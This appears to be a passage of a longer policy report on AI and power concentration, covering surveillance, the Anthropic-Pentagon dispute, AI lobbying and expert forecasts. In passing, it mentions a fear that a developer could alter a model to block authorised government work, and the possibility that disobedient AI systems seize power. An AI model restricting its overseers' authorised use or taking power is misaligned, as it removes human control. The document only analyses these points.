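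Cities whose governments had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with *AI-tocracy*, which found that cameras alone had no effect on unrest but made AI more effective. The likely reason is that cameras can only make people nervous unless a person or software identifies who is being filmed, work that took hundreds of thousands of people in East Germany.

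The nervousness that surveillance causes may also wear off. Chen and Zhan found in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance made Chinese citizens more likely to follow everyday rules, but the effect faded as they got used to it. A government that relied on people feeling watched would have to keep giving them reasons to worry.

### Who buys surveillance abroad

Chinese companies sell these systems around the world. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. Chinese companies were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to their sales of other advanced technology. American companies did not show this pattern.

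But mature democracies made more deals overall, about 18 each compared with 8.5 for the other countries, partly because they are richer. The finding is therefore about who buys from China and doesn't mean that dictators buy most of the world's surveillance AI.

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and that the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time. They found no such decline when mature democracies bought Chinese systems. A government under pressure may buy cameras, harass the opposition and censor newspapers all at once, so these data can't show how much the cameras contributed to the decline. The study shows that threatened governments want surveillance AI, but it doesn't show that the technology kept any of them in power.

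Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a March 2026 report cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). According to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, the report found little independent evidence that the cameras reduce crime and clearer evidence that they appear near protest routes and opposition activity. This evidence, too, shows the governments' aims more clearly than whether the surveillance achieves them.

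### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments use similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive under any type of government. According to Tech Policy Press, its six cases include the licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, a private American company. The researchers chose systems that had been the subject of extensive investigative reporting and leaks, so the cases are better evidence of what is possible than of how common abuse is.

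The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, reports that Indian police have scanned crowds of demonstrators from vans with facial-recognition cameras. Petitioners in two court cases are now asking judges to declare this unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data. Xu notes that the US Congress restricted government surveillance in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed its extent.

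None of this shows that AI has helped an elected government stay in office. The same cameras may do less political harm in a country where courts and legislatures can order the police to switch them off. If this is the main difference between countries, the risk depends more on whether courts and legislatures keep that power than on how good the cameras are.

### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also refuse to supply the tools. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

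On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government had never given this label to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

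Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. A judge in California suspended one designation on 26 March (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

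Both rulings can be right because they apply different laws. The law in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage government systems, while the law in the Washington case doesn't require bad intent, according to a Chinese business report (杨, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*). The Washington judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Their ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

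There is a good argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the government and can remove it, whereas nobody elected Anthropic, and an army has reason to avoid weapons or software that the supplier can restrict. But the Pentagon could have avoided those restrictions by buying from someone else. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court and argued that the law required Hegseth to try less drastic measures first. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors unsure what they can refuse.

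The designation did not ruin Anthropic, whose share sale in November raised about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Excluding a supplier gives a government limited control over it when the supplier has plenty of other customers.

### The June withdrawal

The government's second intervention affected all of Anthropic's customers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to a timeline by the Al Habtoor Research Centre. A commentary in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one unless Congress passed a new law or an existing law allowed it.

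Ten days later the government used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Americans lost access too. The government allowed both models back on 1 July, after 19 days.

OpenAI gave in to the government before receiving any order. On 26 June it confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

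Think tanks with very different politics regard the voluntary scheme as compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it "de facto" pre-approval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, or whether developers may still share models with other governments.

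People disagree about the motive for the June ban. Officials cited security, and it is reasonable to worry about a model that can find weaknesses in software. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system arbitrary and also reports the view that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against revenge as the only motive, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. But officials could have had both motives, and without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated the two companies alike.

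The ban also shows what a government can do to an AI company better than the Pentagon dispute does. Anthropic lost one customer and some contractors' business because of the Pentagon's designation, but the export controls stopped it from selling its best products at all. The government imposed them without a vote in Congress or a trial.

### Europe and China

A law passed by the EU's parliament and member governments gives European officials similar powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company could decide to pay even a fine that large, so restricting sales is probably the stronger threat.

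China's government has the most control over its companies. According to the James Madison Institute, it can veto AI products at home and decide what they may output. It also detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the ruling party. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for new open-source exports.

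| Government | What it can do | Basis | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Block foreign use, delay releases, exclude a supplier | Older export and procurement laws, and an unpublished framework | Courts and Congress |
| European Union | Inspect models, restrict sales, impose fines | A published law on AI | EU courts and lawmakers |
| China | Veto products at home, license exports (draft) | Party and ministry decisions | Nobody outside the ruling party |

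### Restraint, or power for the executive

These events are strong evidence that AI companies don't yet hold more power than states. Anthropic is worth over a trillion dollars, but it took its best models off the market when the government told it to. Such a company seems unlikely to rule in the future, at least while governments command the police.

On an optimistic reading, governments can restrain private power. Somebody has to be able to stop a company from selling a dangerous product, and Anthropic itself has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. On this reading, the problem in June was clumsy execution, which Congress could fix with a law that sets clear criteria and provides a right of appeal.

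The other reading is that power is moving to the executive. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules. Such a policy gives a company that wants its next model approved a reason to please the president. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could begin by asking for safety measures and later ask for control over what models say. Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar worry about AI companies.

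The American events fit the second reading better. Officials acted under old laws and an unpublished framework, and the administration first demanded fewer limits on its own use of AI. It wanted Anthropic to drop, among other limits, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. If Beraja and colleagues are right about what police can do with such tools, a private company's refusal was protecting the public from its own government. That protection is weak because the Pentagon can choose another supplier that accepts its terms.

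Courts acted, but slowly. The California judge suspended one designation after 23 days, but the final rulings came in August and September. The June ban ended before any court could settle whether it was legal. Congress wrote the laws that officials relied on before anyone had to decide who should control a model like Fable 5. The optimistic reading will become much more plausible if Congress now sets public rules that apply to every developer. But if the framework stays secret and companies on good terms with the president get faster approval, that would be hard to explain as public safety.

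All these powers work through companies, so they are weakest over models that people have already downloaded. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. That limits how far any president could control AI, but it also makes a company's refusal less effective, because a police force can run its own copy of an open model without Anthropic's consent.

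## Money, lobbying and elite capture

A company that a government can shut down has a strong reason to influence that government. Elite capture occurs when a wealthy or well-connected minority steers public decisions or public money for its own benefit. People who expect AI to concentrate power usually assume that its owners will succeed in doing this. The richest 1% of American households already hold about a third of the country's wealth. To test whether wealth brings influence over policy, political scientists have compared laws with opinion polls, and development economists have checked who receives public money.

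### Whose wishes become law

The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. He used respondents' incomes to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, with the 50th representing average citizens and the 90th the affluent. He also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change.

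Gilens and Page found that support from average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when analysed separately. When they analysed all three together, the estimated influence was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero. A change that one in five affluent people favoured had an 18% chance of happening, and one that four in five favoured had a 45% chance, so even changes that most affluent people wanted failed more often than not.

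The affluent in this study are not very rich, though. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together (Enns 2026, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*). The data can't measure the influence of billionaires such as the owners of AI companies.

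### Four invented bills

Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (their views have a correlation of 0.94 across the 1,779 questions), so it is hard to tell whose views the government followed. Gilens therefore also tested only the questions where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. On those questions, support among the affluent predicted policy (0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02).

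Enns argues that choosing the questions this way can produce that result by itself. An invented example shows how. Suppose a bill's chance of passing is half the average support of the two groups, plus ten points if the rich like it more than the poor do:

| Bill | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
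| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Support among the poor seems to make no difference. Bills pass 30% of the time on average, whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor favour them. When support among the rich rises by 20 percentage points, the chance of passing rises by ten. Yet the rule gave equal weight to both groups' support, apart from the ten-point bonus.

Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled the real one but gave rich and poor equal influence. Applied to these datasets, Gilens's method typically produced estimates of −0.01 for the influence of the poor and 0.49 for that of the affluent, almost exactly the same as its estimates from the real data. When Enns accounted for the bonus in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

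This doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor. The four bills also fit a rule in which only the rich count, and a bill's chance of passing is 5% plus half the percentage of rich people who support it. Enns found the same problem in his simulations and concludes that the data can't show which income group the government follows. He can show, however, that support among the public as a whole predicts policy at least as well as the positions of business lobbies do.

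In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the bonus simply meant that the rich have an advantage. Enns doubts it, because the bonus also applies to changes that most affluent people oppose. Only 17% of them wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million in 1986, but the cut counts as one the affluent preferred because even fewer of the poor wanted it. Gelman's reading still seems more natural. If changes pass more often when one group likes them more than others do, that group has some kind of advantage, even if lobbyists or the politicians' own opinions are the reason.

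### When the rich and the middle disagree

Another critique, *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017), found that majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. With so few cases, a gap that large would often arise by chance. Changes that only the poor favoured happened about 19% of the time, half as often as changes that only the rich favoured.

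Bashir (2015) got a similar count, and also found that Gilens and Page's main calculation tends to underestimate the influence of the middle. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation*, where he redrew the data 2,000 times at random. The margins of error were nearly the same as before, so the overlap between the groups didn't seem to have made the estimates unstable. He and Page also object to counting majorities, because this treats a 51–49 split the same as an 80–20 split.

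Their other answer matters more for AI. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens, 2015) accepts that the middle often gets the policies it wants, but argues that this happens because the affluent want them too. That would stop if the two groups came to want different things. The teachers in Bakersfield and their lower-paid neighbours all live on wages, so they have similar reasons to care about jobs and taxes on pay. If AI lowered wages in a way that hardly affected people with shares but ruined everyone else, the two groups' wishes would probably diverge, and survey data from 1981 to 2002 would be weak evidence of whose wishes policy would then follow.

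### The same pattern in Europe

Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues (2023) compared Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and found that policy followed the preferences of better-off people more closely in all four. Parties in northern Europe depend much less on private money, so campaign donations may not be the main cause of unequal influence. Other possible reasons are that richer people vote more and that most politicians come from educated and fairly well-off families.

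But Enns thinks much of the European research shares a flaw with the American research, which is that it relies on gaps between what rich and poor people want. Elkjær and Iversen (2020) looked instead at taxes and public spending in rich democracies, and concluded that the middle class largely gets what it wants. So the European evidence doesn't settle the matter either, though it makes it less likely that banning large donations would be enough.

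### How much local elites take

Economists who study poor countries can measure capture more directly, because welfare programmes have lists of recipients. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in Indonesia that varied how much say local elites had in choosing who received benefits, and examined existing programmes. In some existing programmes, relatives of people in formal leadership posts were more likely to receive benefits, but eliminating this favouritism completely would have raised the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

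A rough calculation shows why elite capture can do so little harm. Suppose 30 of a village's 100 households get a benefit, and the ten households related to its leaders each have a 33% chance of getting it instead of 30%. Together, those ten would receive 3.3 benefits on average instead of 3, so capture would redirect 1% of the benefits. The relatives who gained may also be poor themselves.

Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, found that Ugandan schools received only 13% of the grants the central government sent for them between 1991 and 1995. Local officials kept most of the rest. The government then began publishing the grant amounts in newspapers, and by 2001 officials were keeping less than 20% of the grant money.

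Losses can also be large within Indonesia. Benjamin Olken, who also worked on the welfare study, had engineers dig up village roads to estimate their actual cost. Without the threat of an audit, over a quarter of the reported spending was missing. Telling villages that auditors would certainly come reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

The difference probably depends largely on what people can see. Everyone in a village knows whether the headman's cousin got a payment, but few people can tell how much gravel lies under a road, and Ugandan parents didn't know that the grants existed. Leaders also have more to lose when they must face their neighbours or win their votes. Some AI policy decisions are as visible as a cash payment, but many are hard for the public to see, like the amount of gravel under a road.

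### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, reported over $24 million in 2024. These reports leave out lobbying of state governments and grants to think tanks.

The industry's election spending is much larger. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, the Leading the Future network had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. According to The Next Web (2026), the companies mainly want a single national framework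 for AI to replace state laws.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network that wants binding rules for the leading developers. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive personally gave $1 million to the network. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrors the companies' commercial rivalry. Regulation could therefore also help one AI company against another.

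Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists what the main groups achieved:

| Campaign groups | Main backers | Record in the November elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

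In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the news site Transformer the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's committees had done poorly while the pro-safety ones "won big". He considered only one of Leading the Future's races competitive, the Senate contest in South Carolina, and the committee lost that one too.

This is weak evidence that money can't buy elections, because the industry didn't outspend its opponents. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, while pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left afterwards.

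These results are also weak evidence that the pro-safety groups' money worked, because party explains nearly all of them. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. Of the candidates on Gage's list that Public First backed, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost were all Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, who won, and Public First supported a Republican, who lost.

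Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes for Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

The industry may have had more effect in the primaries, where voters choose each party's candidate and fewer people pay attention. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. He lost in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), although he says the spending drew attention to AI. He might have lost anyway, but the spending may still deter other politicians from proposing AI regulation.

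Claims about win rates deserve particular suspicion. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which claimed to have won 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won his Senate race even though crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him out.

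### Forty defeats in 41 local votes

Voters gave a clearer answer on data centres in November, when the industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on them across ten states. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks, according to a report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

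These votes are better evidence about AI than the races for Congress, because the ballot question was only about data centres. They show that voters can still stop some of the world's richest companies from building on a particular site. But local opponents usually have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot, so the 41 places were probably more hostile to data centres than most. A company that loses in one county can also try the next. State-wide limits would be harder to avoid, and Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

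### Decisions that few people watch

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues voters ignore, but often lose once voters take an interest. On this view, the industry could lose nearly every public vote on data centres and still get favourable tax rules, electricity prices, government contracts and technical standards. The US government's framework for reviewing new models is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies shaped it.

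Ohio's tax breaks for data centres drew fairly little attention at first but later became an election issue. According to Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, the Republican Jon Husted recruited data centres and gave them tax breaks as lieutenant governor. Brown, his Senate opponent, later called him "the face of data centers" and took his seat. Voters punished Husted, but only after companies had received their tax breaks.

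Influence can also work through fear. White thinks much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress came from their reputation for winning. If a politician drops a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was, researchers won't find a vote or payment that shows it. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's committees after November. If he is right, the defeats also reduced this hidden influence.

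Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to turn up. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients seem to pay for the connection as well as expertise. Neither result proves that the meetings or connections changed a law.

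Researchers could test whether AI companies have this kind of quiet influence by listing what the companies asked for and comparing how often they succeeded on prominent and obscure issues. They could also check whether the text of new laws matches lobbyists' drafts, or whether legislators stopped speaking about AI after a super PAC threatened them. A rule overriding state AI laws, placed in a long spending bill that Congress has to pass, would be a strong sign of such influence. If the companies did no better on obscure issues than on prominent ones, the argument for quiet influence would be much weaker.

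### The railways

American railways in the nineteenth century were also private infrastructure that everyone came to need, and their owners had great political influence. Congress gave railway companies about 130 million acres of public land, an area larger than California. Insiders at the Union Pacific set up a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, that charged the railway inflated prices, and they sold its shares to members of Congress at a discount. Newspapers exposed the scheme in 1872, and the House censured two of its members. Railways also gave legislators and judges free travel.

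In the 1870s, farmers who had only one railway to ship their grain on won laws in Illinois and other midwestern states that capped what railways could charge. The Supreme Court at first allowed such laws, but in 1886 it barred states from regulating journeys that crossed their borders. The next year Congress created a national regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts soon ruled that it had no power to set rates, and it didn't get that power until 1906.

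For about twenty years, the railways faced weaker state rules and a national regulator with little power over them. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the national commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". The AI industry's demand for one national framework carries the same risk if the national law replaces strict state laws with weaker ones.

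Voters eventually won, and the commission cut what railways could charge. AI companies may be harder for regulators to keep up with, because the best models change every few months, while a railway took years to build and couldn't move. But the public is in some ways better placed now, since a company that dislikes one AI developer's prices can usually switch to another, while a farmer in 1875 often had no other railway to use.

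Historians still disagree about whose interests the commission served. Gabriel Kolko claimed in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway owners had wanted federal regulation because it would end the price wars between them. His claim doesn't fit the owners' long fight in the courts very well, but it fits the commission's later history better. In 1935 Congress gave the commission control over lorries, which were taking the railways' customers. For more than forty years, the commission limited how many firms could compete and what they could charge.

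## Expert forecasts of extreme concentration

Several people have estimated how likely advanced AI is to cause an extreme concentration of power. Their estimates range from 6% to about 60%, partly because they are answering different questions.

### What AI risk specialists expect by 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could add reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons, and could change their own. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the reasons helps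 clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding a definition.

The researchers found experts through their own database, recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The experts rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, and about 80 of them rated power centralisation.

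For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
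| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth, but the top four risks are too close for their order to mean much. Its 18% estimate has a margin of error from 12% to 25%. Experts also expected safeguards to reduce this risk less than those from dangerous capabilities or competition, where they expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by about ten percentage points. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to benefit from it.

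All the experts, whatever their field, then chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5% choosing it. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

### What the 18% measures

The 18% applies to a broad risk that included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, so it is not the chance that a few people take over the world. "Catastrophic" could mean irreversible worldwide authoritarian rule or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of world GDP. Experts with either outcome in mind would have put their points in the same category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths.

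An average can also hide disagreement. If 64 of 80 experts said 5% and the other 16 said 70%, the average would be 18%, although no expert gave a figure close to that. The study found that experts differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, where there are past cases to count.

The estimates may be too high. The respondents volunteered for a survey on AI risk, so they are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, and each rated only the risks they work on. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, often give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists like these do.

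The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least:

1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes probably share causes. But unless they overlap a great deal, the experts' answers imply that at least one catastrophe within five years is more likely than not, which few of the experts may have intended.

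Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, 800 million deaths in one case, so their results don't show how likely superforecasters would consider a concentration of power that kills nobody.

### Fewer than 25 people

A newer estimate defines the outcome much more narrowly. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. It is by the LessWrong forum user nonplus and appeared on 26 November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

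This 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If the first condition has a 70% chance, and the second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 35%. The chance of extreme concentration by this route is then only about 8%. There might be some further risk if AI is less capable or less obedient, though less obedient AI systems might end up with the power themselves.

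Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. In the two largest, either an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. nonplus rates these lower because a government can notice when one of its companies is gaining too much power and step in. The US government showed in June that it can step in, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

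*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) takes the company route more seriously. Cotra expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI, because only AI will be able to defend against other countries' AI. A government would then struggle to shut down an AI company that was its only supplier. Cotra notes that the top few companies are currently within months of each other, so for now a government could switch to another. The danger would be much greater if one company used AI to speed up its own research and left the rest behind.

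The autocracy route is also disputed. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. If so, a dictator who relied on it would be less secure at home, though his country could still take the lead in AI. China would have to overcome its large disadvantage in computing capacity to do that.

nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make these judgements consistent with each other, but it can't make them more accurate.

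### How small judgements multiply

A route to extreme concentration needs several things to happen in turn. For example, an autocracy takes the lead in AI, its ruler gets personal control of the best systems, the army and officials can't stop him, and nobody reverses it later. The chance of the whole route is the product of the four chances:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
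| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

Few people can tell a 50% chance from a 70% chance when the event has never happened. A forecaster who is unsure whether each step has a 50% or a 70% chance could put the whole route anywhere from 6% to 24%.

Forecasters also have to estimate each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. The chance that an army couldn't stop its ruler might be 30% today but 90% once he controls the best AI. If the other three steps are each 50% likely, the probability of the whole route is 4% using the first figure and 11% using the second. Forecasters who forget this will underestimate the probability of long chains, especially if they also give a cautious estimate for every step.

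Adding routes raises the estimate instead. Four independent routes of 6% each give a 22% chance that at least one succeeds, and six give 31%. A forecaster can therefore reach a high estimate by listing many unlikely routes, or a low one by dividing a single route into many steps, without learning anything new about AI.

### A simulation that ends in autocracy

A simulation posted on an online forum reaches a much gloomier result about the slow version of the claim, in which nobody has to seize power. It follows the share of economic power held by the leading AI companies and the strength of society's reaction. People start to see job losses as a crisis after about a year and a half, and laws follow two and a half years later. The laws then lose force as the companies gain influence over politicians and regulators:

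net reaction = strength of the laws × (1 − elite capture)

In the forecast's base case, the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027, and the companies reach 60% of economic power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. The forecast gives a 55% to 65% chance of "stable autocracy or functional equivalent" within 20 years, meaning that ten or fewer entities irreversibly control more than 60% of the world's economic power. Those entities would average at least 6% each, about ten times Walmart's revenue as a share of world GDP. Today even the largest national economy accounts for no more than a quarter of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours.

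The result depends heavily on how far elite capture can go. If the laws reach 80% of full strength and capture reaches 90%, the net reaction is 8%, which is about where the simulation ends up. If capture stops at 50% instead, the net reaction is 40%. According to the paper, the limit on capture is the part of the model with the least evidence behind it.

The model bases its rate of capture on the recent growth in lobbying, including the sevenfold rise in OpenAI's spending between 2023 and 2024. Spending that starts near zero can't keep growing that fast. If it did, OpenAI would spend nearly $30 billion on lobbying in 2029. The November elections don't fit the assumption well either, because groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's groups.

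The model also assumes that the leading AI companies act more or less as a bloc. If they compete on price or support rival politicians, no single group has the 60% total that the model calculates. The author accepts that the model gives too little weight to rivalry between the United States and China and leaves out limits on energy. One input errs in the other direction, because the simulation assumes that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and it now doubles about twice as fast.

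### What forecasting sites predict

Forecasters on public websites mostly give lower probabilities, at least for companies. In 2024 Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, ran a series of questions about the world five years after AGI, conditional on humans not being extinct by then (*‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*). *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 59 forecasters, who in late 2025 put the chance at 6%. They also gave a 6% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy.

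The result of the second question depends heavily on how the forecasts are combined. In an earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?*, the median of 32 forecasts was 7% and the mean was 14.1%. That gap would appear if, for instance, 28 people forecast 7% and four forecast 64%. The headline number is the median, which would still be 7% however high those four forecasts were. The Delphi study's 18% is a mean, so high forecasts from worried experts raise it.

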